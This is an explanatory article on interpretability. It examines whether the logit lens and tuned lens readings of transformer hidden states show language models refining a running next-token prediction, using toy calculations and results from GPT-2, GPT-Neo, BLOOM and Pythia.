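# Do the logit lens and the tuned lens show that GPT-style models update a running prediction?

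## What does it mean to say that a language model updates a running prediction?

GPT-style language models process text through a fixed sequence of layers, then assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The logit lens and the tuned lens each take the numbers the model has computed by the end of a given layer and convert them into probabilities for the next token, as though that layer were the last. The later the layer, the more these probabilities tend to resemble the model's actual output, and many researchers conclude that the model forms a prediction early and that each layer revises it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a layer as making an incremental update to a "latent prediction of the next token". That description combines several claims about the model, and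 evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

### From text to a next-token distribution

GPT-style models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) first applied the logit lens to GPT-2, an OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model outputs a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The model makes predictions at every position at once, using only the tokens up to that position. At position 5, for example, it uses the first five tokens to predict the sixth.

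Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2, which then passes through 48 layers. The vector that the model keeps for one token position after a given layer is the hidden state. A layer has two parts. Attention gathers information from the hidden states at the current and earlier positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then transforms each position by itself. Neither part replaces the hidden state. Both add to it:

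h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Here h(l) is the hidden state after l layers, and F is everything the next layer adds. F also depends on the earlier positions, but the notation leaves this out. Every layer adds its output to the hidden state, and the sequence of hidden states at one position is called the residual stream.

Normalisation keeps the numbers in a steady range. Before attention or the MLP processes a hidden state, the model subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Some models, such as Llama 2, skip the subtraction. After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials,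 so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that, because the unembedding is linear, the final logits are a sum to which every attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention block) and every MLP contributes directly. (The final normalisation rescales the whole sum.) The partial sum after layer 12, for example, need not be a sensible guess at the next word. Suppose that three layers contribute +5, −9 and +6 to the logit of "trumpet" minus the logit of "horn". The running total goes from 5 to −4 to 2, so it strongly favours "trumpet", then strongly favours "horn", and ends in favour of "trumpet" again. We have to measure trained models to find out whether their partial sums swing like this or move steadily.

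The measurements use three main quantities. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. Training lowers this loss. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so a model that always gives the actual next token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4. KL divergence measures how far one distribution q is from another, p, by averaging the logarithm of p/q over the tokens, weighted by p. If the final output splits evenly between "trumpet" and "horn", and a middle layer's reading gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.74 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.53 bits, so KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense. After a reader's comment, nostalgebraist conceded that this makes it misleading to picture the distributions as travelling along a path towards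 the output.

Cross-entropy compares a prediction with the actual text, while KL divergence, as researchers use it with the lenses, compares a middle layer's prediction with the model's final prediction, even when that final prediction is wrong.

### Who decides what a middle layer predicts?

Researchers had been decoding hidden states for years before the logit lens, mostly with probes. A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the hidden state. High accuracy shows that the hidden state contains the information in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model depends on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that a hidden state can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a sufficiently flexible probe may compute the property itself instead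 of finding it in the hidden state. A simple probe may also miss information that is present in a form it cannot decode.

The two lenses are similar to probes, with the next-token distribution as the property of interest. The logit lens needs no training and applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to the hidden state at a middle layer. The tuned lens first passes the hidden state through a translator, an affine map (a matrix and a bias vector) that researchers train separately for each layer. Both lenses produce a prediction trajectory, the sequence of distributions from successive layers at one position. In an example from Northeastern's *Week 1*, a university course page on interpretability, the top token for the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" goes from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn", stays at "horn" and ends at "trumpet".

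The model never outputs "jazz" or "horn" at intermediate layers. In normal operation, each layer passes its hidden state directly to the next, without multiplying it by the unembedding. The observer has to construct what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer, and there is more than one way to do so. The logit lens treats everything the remaining layers would have added as zero. Belrose and colleagues call that choice "somewhat arbitrary" because the later layers' additions may not average to zero across texts. The network may then have come to rely on that average, and a hidden state without it may be unlike anything the unembedding normally receives. The observer could instead add a constant or apply a trained map, and each choice can give a different "prediction at layer 12" from the same hidden state.

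The evidence that a model updates a running prediction has to come from which tokens a middle layer's distribution favours, and from what happens to the output when someone alters the hidden state. The mere existence of that distribution means little, because softmax produces one from any list of numbers, including random ones.

### The five claims and what would test them

The general idea is called iterative inference, the hypothesis that each layer makes a small update that improves a prediction already present in the hidden state. It comes from work on residual networks for image recognition. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposed that successive layers refine one estimate of the same features. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) gave a stricter definition,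 in which each update moves the hidden state towards lower loss. The rival hypothesis is what Greff and colleagues call the representation view, in which each layer computes a new and more abstract level of features. If that view is right, the middle layers would hold features used to work out an answer, rather than an early version of the answer. For language models, the iterative inference hypothesis consists of five claims.

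The *convergence claim* is that the distributions read from successive layers approach the final output. To test it, researchers compute the KL divergence between the output and each layer's reading over many tokens and check whether it falls with depth. A cruder check is to track the rank of the model's eventual top token from layer to layer. A divergence that stays flat until the last layer or two, or that falls and then climbs again, would count against the claim. But the claim is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because the logit lens applied after the last layer gives the model's output, so the divergence must reach zero there, and researchers train the tuned lens to match the output. The more informative evidence is how early and how steadily the divergence falls, and whether it falls differently in a deep network that nobody thinks keeps a running prediction.

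Under the *shared-format claim*, layers encode the running prediction in the same way, so one readout works on many layers. If the logit lens gives sensible results on the middle layers of many different models, that supports the claim, because the lens uses only the final layer's readout. A translator trained on layer 10 that also works on layer 14 would support it too. It would count against the claim if every layer needed its own translator and those translators failed on neighbouring layers. The documentation of the *Tuned Lens* software justifies training translators on the grounds that representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched" from one layer to the next.

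The *loss-lowering claim* is that each layer's update moves the hidden state in a direction that reduces the prediction loss. Researchers can test this without a lens by comparing the update with the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The claim gains support if the two point in broadly opposite directions (a negative cosine) at layer after layer, while a zero or positive cosine counts against it. The size of the cosine also matters. A hidden state has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and when the cosine is just below zero, most of the update lies in directions that don't immediately lower the loss.

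Only an intervention can test the *causal-use claim*, that later layers produce the output using the features a lens reads. Researchers find a direction in the hidden state that the lens depends on, erase it or swap in its value from another text, and run the remaining layers. According to Belrose and colleagues, a direction with a large effect on the lens's reading should also have a large effect on the output, and the two effects should agree. For example, an edit that doubles the probability of "dog" in the reading should change the output in a similar way. If an edit transforms the reading but doesn't change the output, that would be evidence against the claim. It would not be conclusive, because Barez and colleagues warn that behaviour can survive an erasure when the model holds a redundant copy of the information or reaches the same answer by another route.

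The *completeness claim*, the most ambitious, is that refining the next-token prediction is all, or nearly all, that the layers do. An experiment would strongly support it if removing everything except the next-token guess from each hidden state left the model predicting text as well as before. Evidence that the layers do substantial work that a next-token reading leaves out, such as computing an intermediate result in a calculation or storing information about later tokens, would count against it. The architecture gives a reason to expect such work. Attention at position 9 draws on hidden states at position 5, so training adjusts what the model computes at position 5 partly to lower the loss at position 9. A layer can therefore be useful at position 5 without improving the guess about token 6. nostalgebraist gave a similar caveat in the original post, presenting the lens as a view of only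 some of what is going on.

### Convergence without the rest

A model could satisfy the convergence claim and fail the other four. For the shared format, nostalgebraist imagines a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer begins by rotating the vector in some arbitrary way. The rotation loses no information and the output is the same, but the unembedding would produce nonsense from the middle layers. A separate trained map for each layer could undo the rotations and recover the converging distributions. So when the logit lens fails on a model, the failure is evidence against a shared format but little evidence about whether a running prediction exists.

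The post also suggests why real models might not do this. A layer adds to its input, so it keeps the old format by default and would have to learn a rotation. Weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of the weights, also discourages large changes. Roughly, one change of size 1 adds a penalty of 1, while ten changes of size 0.1 add a total penalty of 0.1, so training favours many small steps. But small steps in a constant format could produce a good deal of convergence whether or not any layer revises a prediction in a meaningful sense.

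A model may also converge on the wrong token. If the text continues "Miles Davis plays the piano", readings that move from "thing" to "trumpet" approach the model's final output, while the probability of "piano" may drop at every step. This cannot be the usual pattern over a large body of text, because a well-trained model's final output should predict the text better than its middle layers do. Readings that approach the final output will therefore mostly become more accurate. An average can still hide a layer that reliably pushes the prediction in the wrong direction and that later layers correct.

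The causal-use claim could be false even if lens readings converge on the output. A hidden state could, for example, have two parts, A and B, where the lens reads A and the later layers use only B. Each layer does its work in B and leaves a rough copy of the result in A, and the last layer replaces the contents of A with the answer computed from B. The readings would then converge on the output, but erasing A at layer 12 would not change that output. The Northeastern course page raises the possibility that the tokens decoded from real models are also by-products that play no part in the computation. For the logit lens, the additive design makes the extreme case somewhat less likely, because whatever an early layer writes in the unembedding's format stays in the sum and reaches the output unless a later layer cancels it. But the causal-use claim also requires the later layers to use what was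 written, and they may not use it at all.

A model's hidden state can also hold information other than its next-token prediction. For example, a layer may refine that prediction and also store a name that the model will need forty tokens later. A lens that outputs only a next-token distribution could show the refined prediction without revealing the name.

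## What does the logit lens show, and on which models does it fail?

Written as a formula, the logit lens is

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W_U

where LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is its unembedding matrix.

Belrose and colleagues derive the formula from the way each layer adds to the residual stream. In a model with L layers, the final hidden state is the hidden state after layer l plus everything the later layers add, so the output logits are

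LayerNorm( h(l) + F(h(l)) + F(h(l+1)) + … + F(h(L−1)) ) W_U

Setting every F to zero leaves LayerNorm(h(l)) W_U, which is the logit lens.

Suppose a toy model has two numbers per hidden state and three tokens in its vocabulary. Its unembedding holds the vector (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "London" and (1, 1) for "the". Ignoring normalisation, a token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the hidden state. If the hidden state after layer 1 is (0.5, 1.0), the logit of "Paris" is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1.0 = 1, while "London" gets 2 and "the" gets 1.5. Exponentiating the three logits gives 2.72, 7.39 and 4.48, which sum to 14.59, so the probability of "Paris" is 2.72 / 14.59, or 0.19. The same steps give the other rows.

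| After layer | Hidden state | Logits (Paris, London, the) | P(Paris) | P(London) | P(the) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1.0) | 1, 2, 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 2 | (1.5, 0.75) | 3, 1.5, 2.25 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 3 | (2.5, 0.5) | 5, 1, 3 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The KL divergence between the final output and the reading is 1.68 bits after layer 1, 0.29 bits after layer 2, and zero after layer 3. Layers 2 and 3 each add (1, −0.25) to the hidden state, and each addition raises the logit of "Paris" by 2 and lowers that of "London" by 0.5. The reading after layer 1 leaves out both additions, so its logit for "Paris" is 1, compared with 5 in the final output.

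If layer 3 had added (−1, 2) instead, the model would have answered "London", but the readings after layers 1 and 2 would have been the same, because the lens doesn't use the later layers. So when the readings converge on the output in a real model, we learn something about how the later layers behave.

### GPT-2 in 2020

nostalgebraist tried the lens on the largest GPT-2, which has 1,558 million parameters, and took the main example from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. (A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, had introduced essentially the same technique a few months before.) In the earliest layers the top guesses were sometimes nonsense. After that came words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, although some positions skipped a stage.

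Many of the early guesses were wrong but sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", though the model's final output was the correct "oregressive". After "GPT-3, an", it gave "enormous" and "massive". After "model with 175", the early guess was "million" and the final output was a comma, but the actual next word was "billion". Here the readings converged on the model's output while moving away from "million", which looks like the better guess.

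The sensible mistakes are good evidence for a shared format, at least in GPT-2. If the middle layers used an unrelated format, the logit lens would be very unlikely to produce a sensible wrong guess like "enormous".

The post also tracked the rank of the model's eventual top token at each layer. In most cases, that token was among the top few candidates by the middle layers, even where their order was still wrong. The KL divergence from the final output, which compares the whole distributions, fell fairly smoothly after the first layer. *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (Kongmanee, 2025) reports the same general pattern in a 12-layer GPT-2 given a sentence about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The correct word often appeared around the middle layers, and later layers raised its probability. Easy function words, such as "of" after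 "field", appeared early and stayed.

A good rank can be misleading, though, because the lens favours common tokens. GPT-2's final normalisation includes a learned shift, and multiplying that shift by the unembedding gives each token a constant score, whatever the text. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a 2026 post that compares the logit lens with a newer method on the smallest GPT-2, this constant had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of a token's frequency. At the earliest layer, the model's eventual top token had a rank of 43 in the lens's reading, but a rank of 910 after the constant was subtracted.

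That is still in the top 2% of the vocabulary, so the hidden state itself contributed something. But much of the apparent early prediction came from a term the lens adds to every reading. The post is by a self-described beginner who used AI to write the code and tested only 60 prompts, so I trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

### What happens to the input token?

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector back into token scores, so applying the lens before the first layer returns roughly the token the model has just received. In nostalgebraist's tests, the resemblance to the input collapsed after the first layer, and from then on the readings were closer to the final output. nostalgebraist, who had expected a gradual change from input to output across the layers, speculated that GPT-2 "mostly 'thinks in predictive space'", turning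 each input into a prediction immediately and then refining it.

KL divergence exaggerated this collapse, because it becomes very large when one distribution gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the other. Before the first layer, the logit lens puts nearly all the probability on the input token, which is rarely a plausible next token, and almost none on the tokens that are likely in the final output. The KL values in the post went well beyond 30, where the colour scale stopped.

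After readers pointed out that KL is not a distance, the post added a comparison in the other direction, which in effect measures how probable the input token is under each layer's reading. The jump after the first layer was still there but far smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is high for a vocabulary of about 50,000, though this depended on the context. The ranks of three commas in the same passage changed in clearly different ways across the layers. The rank stayed especially high for "plasma", a rare word that the model would have to copy later.

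One commenter suggested that the jump occurs because a single token's vector can support only a prediction based on that token, until the first layer adds information from the rest of the text. If so, we should expect a large early change in a model that refines a prediction, since most of the relevant evidence arrives at once.

That seems right to me, but it doesn't explain how the model retains information about the input afterwards. nostalgebraist considered whether a token such as "plasma" might be stored as "the kind of word that comes after plasma", which would look like a prediction through the lens. One objection was that the layers have separate weights, so each would have to learn the translation for itself. Another was that the earliest readings are often oddities such as "Garland" rather than naive guesses. The model can evidently copy words from earlier in the input, so the hidden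 states must retain more about the input than the lens's top-ranked tokens show.

### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M

nostalgebraist explained the smooth GPT-2 readings by residual connections and weight decay. If that were the whole explanation, the lens should work on any transformer built and trained in roughly the same way. It does not.

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the logit lens on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and it failed to extract useful information. In a forum comment about the notebook from that test, Arora calls the lens "basically useless" for GPT-Neo, saying it gave extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last, although it worked a little better on the larger versions. In the same notebook, the lens gave decent readings for GPT-2 at several sizes, so size alone does not explain the difference.

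To rescue the method, nostalgebraist kept the last layer in place. Writing F_L for the update that the last layer adds, the extended formula, as Belrose and colleagues give it, is

LogitLens_ext(h) = LayerNorm(h + F_L(h)) W_U

One variant of the logit lens runs the middle hidden state through the last layer before applying the unembedding. If the network stores its predictions in a different format that the last layer converts, the conversion now happens before the unembedding. This helped only partly, and on GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues still found no interpretable predictions before layer 21. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because the last layer was trained on hidden states from the layer just before it. When it receives one from layer 5, the output mixes what layer 5 had computed with whatever the last layer does to an unfamiliar input.

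The lens can miss a prediction that is already in the hidden state, as the toy model shows. Suppose every hidden state before the last layer carries an extra (0, 3), and the last layer always subtracts it. The state after layer 2 becomes (1.5, 3.75), and the lens gives "London" a probability of 0.90 and "Paris" about 0.01. The model's output doesn't change, but because the extra amount is the same for every text, the lens would favour "London" at layer 2 on almost any text. The smallest GPT-Neo has something similar, since its input vectors all share a large common component, but that alone doesn't establish why the lens fails on its later layers.

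The logit lens fails differently on BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers, the lens's top token was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. In BLOOM-560M, the lens gave the input token a very high probability at many layers and positions. Given the text "Miles Davis plays the", for example, the lens would predict another "the" as the next token.

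This is the reverse of what happened in GPT-2, where the input seemed to vanish after one layer. An echo is easy to produce when a token's input and output vectors are similar, because a hidden state that retains much of the input vector will score highly for that token. Similar vectors aren't enough to cause an echo, though, since GPT-2 uses one matrix for both and does not echo. A model that echoes its input at some layer may also have made a prediction by then. The input token may have a larger component in the hidden state than the prediction does, and softmax exaggerates differences in size.

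These cases count against the strong version of the shared-format claim, that the final unembedding works at every layer of every model. The idea that a model immediately converts its input into "predictive space" rests on the GPT-2 family alone, and the lens readings from BLOOM and OPT-125M would have suggested the opposite. Later summaries sometimes blur the differences between models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the lens as failing entirely on BLOOM and OPT, but the echo that Belrose and colleagues describe concerns the 125-million-parameter OPT in particular.

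### How biased are the readings?

Even where the lens gives sensible words, it may favour some tokens across the board. Belrose and colleagues measure this by averaging. For each vocabulary token v, take the probability that the lens gives v at a certain layer and average it over every position in a large body of text. Call the result q(v). Do the same with the model's final output to get p(v). The lens is unbiased at that layer if q(v) = p(v) for every token, and the size of the bias is the KL divergence of q from p:

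bias = Σ p(v) log₂( p(v) / q(v) )

This is a much easier test than agreeing with the model on each text. A lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned p, the average distribution, would have no bias but would be useless. A middle layer's prediction can also be uncertain without being biased. If the hidden state does not yet distinguish between "Paris" and "London" as the next word, the prediction can give each half the probability and still be correct on average over many texts.

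On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the last layer kept in place. For comparison, Belrose and colleagues measured the bias of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model's final output relative to that of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. It was 0.0068 bits, roughly 600 to 700 times smaller than the lens's bias on GPT-Neo. The small Pythia model is a far worse predictor than the large one, but it has learned how often each token occurs.

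A bias of 4 bits means that the lens's average probability for a token is typically too low by a factor of 16, if we weight tokens by how often the model predicts them. At 5 bits the factor is 32. Averaging distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so the average KL divergence across individual positions is at least as large as the bias.

The figure of 4 to 5 bits comes from GPT-Neo-2.7B, a model on which the lens was already known to work badly, so it shouldn't be read as typical. Belrose and colleagues do say that the lens is biased even when it is useful, and the frequency constant in GPT-2 shows that a reading can depend heavily on something other than the text. But a researcher using another model would need to measure the bias again.

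### Can we read the trajectory as changing beliefs?

Researchers often describe the lens's readings as what the model believes at each layer. The original post did so, putting the word in quotation marks, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls a reading the model's "current belief", though it warns about noise in early layers. Belrose and colleagues cite the lens's bias as a reason not to take this literally.

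Their argument starts from the rule that nobody should be able to predict which way a rational agent will change its mind. If I expect to think tomorrow that rain is 70% likely, I already have reason to think so today. More exactly, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities I might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely I am to hold each. Someone who breaks this rule will accept bets that lose money on average.

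Suppose that the lens at layer 10 gives "the" an average probability of 1%, while the final output gives it 5%, and that "the" makes up 5% of the text. At every position we buy a ticket that pays $1 if the next token is "the", at the price the lens implies. On average, a ticket costs 1 cent and pays 5 cents, so we gain 4 cents per position, and the profit grows without limit as the text gets longer. To do this, we only need to know which tokens the lens undervalues. The argument concludes that we cannot interpret a biased trajectory as a rational agent updating its beliefs on new evidence.

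The argument has a small gap, because the bias compares the lens with the model's final output, while the bets pay out on the actual next token. If the final output were wrong about how common "the" is, the expected profit could disappear. I don't think this matters much for a well-trained model, because getting average token frequencies right is one of the easiest ways to lower the loss, as the tiny difference between the two Pythia models suggests.

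A more serious objection is that layers are not days. At any one position the text is fixed before the first layer runs, so some of what changes between layers is the result of calculation and not of new evidence. A person doing a long multiplication may revise an estimate without having learned anything about the world, and it seems harsh to call the first estimate irrational. (Attention complicates this, since it does bring information from earlier positions into the hidden state.)

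But the objection doesn't excuse this kind of bias in the lens, because correcting an average requires no calculation about the particular text. If the lens undervalues "the" everywhere, raising that word's logit by a fixed amount everywhere would help, and even an agent with very little time to think could do that.

So I think the argument succeeds against the literal reading of the logit lens as a record of rational belief, but it does not show that the model lacks a running prediction. In the toy model with the hidden (0, 3), the lens is so biased towards "London" that a bettor could make a lot of money by betting against its probabilities. This bias arises entirely because we read the state without subtracting a constant that the model will later subtract. The model never uses the probabilities that the bettor exploits.

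Iterative inference also doesn't require rational belief. Newton's method for finding the square root of 2, starting from 2, gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Each step predictably lowers the existing estimate and also improves it. A model could refine its predictions in the same way, for instance by starting with too little weight on function words and adding more at each layer. Such predictable movement would show that the model isn't an ideal Bayesian, but all five claims about iterative inference could still be true.

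### The lens on models of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the logit lens on current models, usually with more restrictions than in 2020. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, applies it only to the last ten layers because earlier readings can be poorly calibrated, and treats the results as a sign of what one can decode, not as direct causal evidence. Barez and colleagues take the same view in their survey. They say that predictions are generally diffuse in early layers and narrow in later ones, but that for some complicated patterns the distribution may stay flat until the last few layers.

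Results still vary by model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used the logit lens to choose a layer for steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state to change the output. On Google's small Gemma-2-2B, the layer chosen with the lens was the best or nearly the best of all 26 for four of five kinds of task. On one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the lens's score for geography questions at layer 27 was 0.002, and adding a trained translator raised it to 0.576. The paper describes this as an anomaly of the final layer.

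A failure in the final layer is odd, since the lens applied there should return the model's own output. A mistake in extracting the hidden state could explain it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of answers that models can encode but fail to give, corrected an earlier version of its analysis that normalised the hidden state twice, and so applied the learned scale twice. In five Qwen3 models, the faulty version matched the model's own top token at most 34% of the time, compared with at least 98% after the correction. I don't know whether the anomaly at layer 27 has the same cause. Anyone who reports that the lens fails on a new model can check for such a mistake by confirming that the reading after the last layer reproduces the output.

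*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can stand in for closed ones, replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found no sign of a significant effect on its results, though this was an exploratory check with a single random seed. *LatentLens* (2026) applied the logit lens to hidden states at image positions in models that combine a language model with an image encoder, a use it wasn't designed for. The logit lens worked reasonably well on one pairing, OLMo with CLIP, but a method built for the purpose did much better on every model tested.

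*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds a direction in the hidden state associated with a model noticing its own errors, and uses the logit lens to help label it. Multiplying the direction by the unembedding shows which tokens it favours. In late layers of two reasoning models, these included "Wait", "Nope" and several Chinese words for "but". This use of the lens doesn't read any layer's running guess. Adding the direction to a hidden state would raise the logits of those words, whatever the model was about to predict.

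Even an ordinary lens reading may not be a guess at the next token. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool for exploring open models with the lens, and one of its examples begins "The Eiffel Tower is in". At the position of "Tower", the hidden state after layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Neither is a likely continuation of "The Eiffel Tower", and the actual next word is "is". The hidden state appears to hold facts about the tower that the model will need a few words later, and the lens can display them only as candidates for the next token.

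## How does the tuned lens correct the logit lens?

In the toy model where every hidden state carried an extra (0, 3), subtracting that vector before applying the unembedding would bring the reading for "Paris" after layer 2 back to 0.59. Nobody knows the right correction for a real model in advance, so Belrose and colleagues learn one from data for each layer. Their tuned lens adds a constant vector and a matrix to the logit lens, each of which fixes a different problem.

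### A constant in place of the missing layers

The later layers' additions may not average to zero, so Belrose and colleagues replace the zero that the logit lens assumes with a learned vector b:

LogitLens_debiased(h) = LogitLens(h + b)

In the toy model, the best b after layer 2 would include the (0, −3) that the last layer always adds. Each layer has its own b, with one entry per dimension of the hidden state, or 1,600 entries in the largest GPT-2.

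Because b is the same for every text, it can help correct a lens that gives "the" too low a probability everywhere, but it can't show whether a particular text is about France or England.

### Why a constant is not enough

Another version of the toy model leaves out the extra amount. Instead, it stores its hidden state after layer 2 rotated by 90 degrees, and layer 3 rotates it back. The state (1.5, 0.75) becomes (−0.75, 1.5). The logits are then −1.5 for "Paris", 3 for "London" and 0.75 for "the", so the logit lens gives "London" a probability of 0.90 and "Paris" 0.01.

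Adding a constant vector to every state cannot correct this. In another text, the unrotated state would be (0.75, 1.5) and the lens should give "London" 0.59. The rotated state is (−1.5, 0.75), and the logit lens again gives "London" 0.90 and "Paris" 0.01. The readings for the two texts are identical, and they stay identical if we add the same vector to both states.

A matrix can tell them apart. The matrix that turns (x, y) into (y, −x) undoes the rotation, and the lens then gives "Paris" 0.59 on the first text and "London" 0.59 on the other. Adding a learned matrix A for each layer produces the full formula:

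TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

Together, A and b form the translator for that layer.

Real models also seem to change their format with depth, though less neatly. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of hidden states at different layers of Pythia-12B. These matrices record how much each entry of the hidden state varies across texts and how the entries vary together. The researchers treated each matrix as a long list of numbers and measured the cosine similarity between them. Layers that were further apart had less similar covariances, which they call representational drift. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, whose format is the one the logit lens assumes.

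The drift looked smooth only with two outlier dimensions removed, both of which appear at layer 4. Outlier or "rogue" dimensions are a few entries of the hidden state that vary far more than the rest, so they can hide changes in the other entries. Suppose three uncorrelated entries have variances of 100, 4 and 1 at one layer and 100, 1 and 4 at another. The cosine similarity between the two covariance matrices is 0.999, but it falls to 0.47 without the first entry.

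Outliers can also distort a reading directly, through the final normalisation. If a hidden state has 1,600 entries of typical size 1, changing one of them to 100 raises their standard deviation from about 1 to about 2.7. The normalisation divides by this standard deviation, which shrinks all the other entries. When an outlier is large in the middle layers and the last layers would have reduced it, the logit lens decodes a state in which the outlier is still large and the other entries have been shrunk. A translator can shrink the outlier before the normalisation.

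However, covariance describes the whole hidden state, so some of the drift may come from information unrelated to the next token. The drift is a reason to try a matrix, but it doesn't establish that the prediction itself changes format. To find out, we have to check whether the matrix improves the readings, and why.

### Training on the model's own output

To train the translators, Belrose and colleagues freeze the model, run it on ordinary text, and adjust A and b to minimise the average of

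KL( final output ‖ TunedLens(h) )

over all positions.

Each translator is trained to match the model's final output rather than to predict the actual next token, as the model itself was. This is a form of distillation, in which one predictor learns to imitate another's full distribution. Suppose a text continues with "London", the model's final output favours "Paris", and the hidden state after layer 2 contains a clue pointing to "London" that no later layer uses. A translator trained on actual next tokens would learn to use the clue and would output "London" at layer 2, as if the model had found the right answer and then abandoned it. A translator trained on the model's own output gains nothing from the clue, because the final output doesn't depend on it.

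*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) also warns that tuned lenses trained on the true next-token distribution may reveal mechanisms the model never uses. The paper tests models on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes with known rules, so the true distribution is available. It trains lenses on that distribution despite this risk because its question is whether useful structure exists in the hidden states at all. It trains another set on the model's own output.

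Each translator starts as the identity, so training begins from the logit lens and moves away from it only where that lowers the loss. Belrose and colleagues train for 250 steps of 2^18 (262,144) tokens, or about 65.5 million tokens. They say a full set of translators takes under an hour to train on one machine with eight A40 GPUs.

The tuned lens has fewer parameters to train partly because it keeps the model's own unembedding. For the largest GPT-2, each layer's translator has a 1,600 × 1,600 matrix and a vector of 1,600 entries, or about 2.6 million numbers in total. A new unembedding would need 50,257 × 1,600, or about 80 million, for each layer. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding also took many more steps and larger batches, and often ended with a worse perplexity.

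### How much better are the readings?

On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, but the tuned lens gave sensible top tokens in the earlier layers too. The example text was the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

Belrose and colleagues compared the two lenses on 16.4 million tokens from each model's validation data, or from a substitute where that data wasn't public. Across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens consistently had a lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its results varied less between models. On BLOOM-560M, they also tested both lenses with the model's last layer kept in place, a change nostalgebraist had tried in order to fix the logit lens. The tuned lens had a much lower perplexity whether or not the last layer was kept, so keeping that layer doesn't provide all the benefit of a translator.

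The tuned lens also had much less systematic preference for some tokens than the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens was off by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This is the least surprising of the results, because training almost guarantees it. If each token's logit had its own adjustable constant, the slope of the KL loss with respect to that constant would be the difference between the lens's average probability for the token and the model's. The loss would therefore reach its minimum only when the two averages were equal for every token. In the largest GPT-2, a translator has only 1,600 constants for 50,257 tokens, so it can't match every average exactly, but it can remove most of the error. We can therefore conclude from low bias that the training worked, but we learn little from it about how the model represents a prediction.

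Perplexity on new text is a harder test because it falls only if the lens picks out likely tokens at individual positions. The lens can do that only if an affine map can extract the relevant information from the hidden state. The tuned lens's lower perplexity on GPT-Neo and BLOOM is good evidence that the logit lens missed such information in their middle layers. This supports the convergence claim for models that had looked like counterexamples.

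The tuned lens provides much less support for the shared-format claim. Belrose and colleagues compare it to model stitching, in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. Earlier work found that an affine map can join two independently trained networks with little loss in performance, even though nothing in their training made them use the same format. An affine map can presumably also connect two layers of one model that encode the prediction quite differently. So a translator that works on layer 10 doesn't show that layer 10 uses the output format, or even the same format as layer 14.

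Both lenses also rely on a design in which each layer normalises its input but not the running sum. Belrose and colleagues left out OPT-350M, which normalises the sum after each addition. The restriction excludes few current models, since almost all recent transformers use the first design, according to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024).

### Does fine-tuning break the translators?

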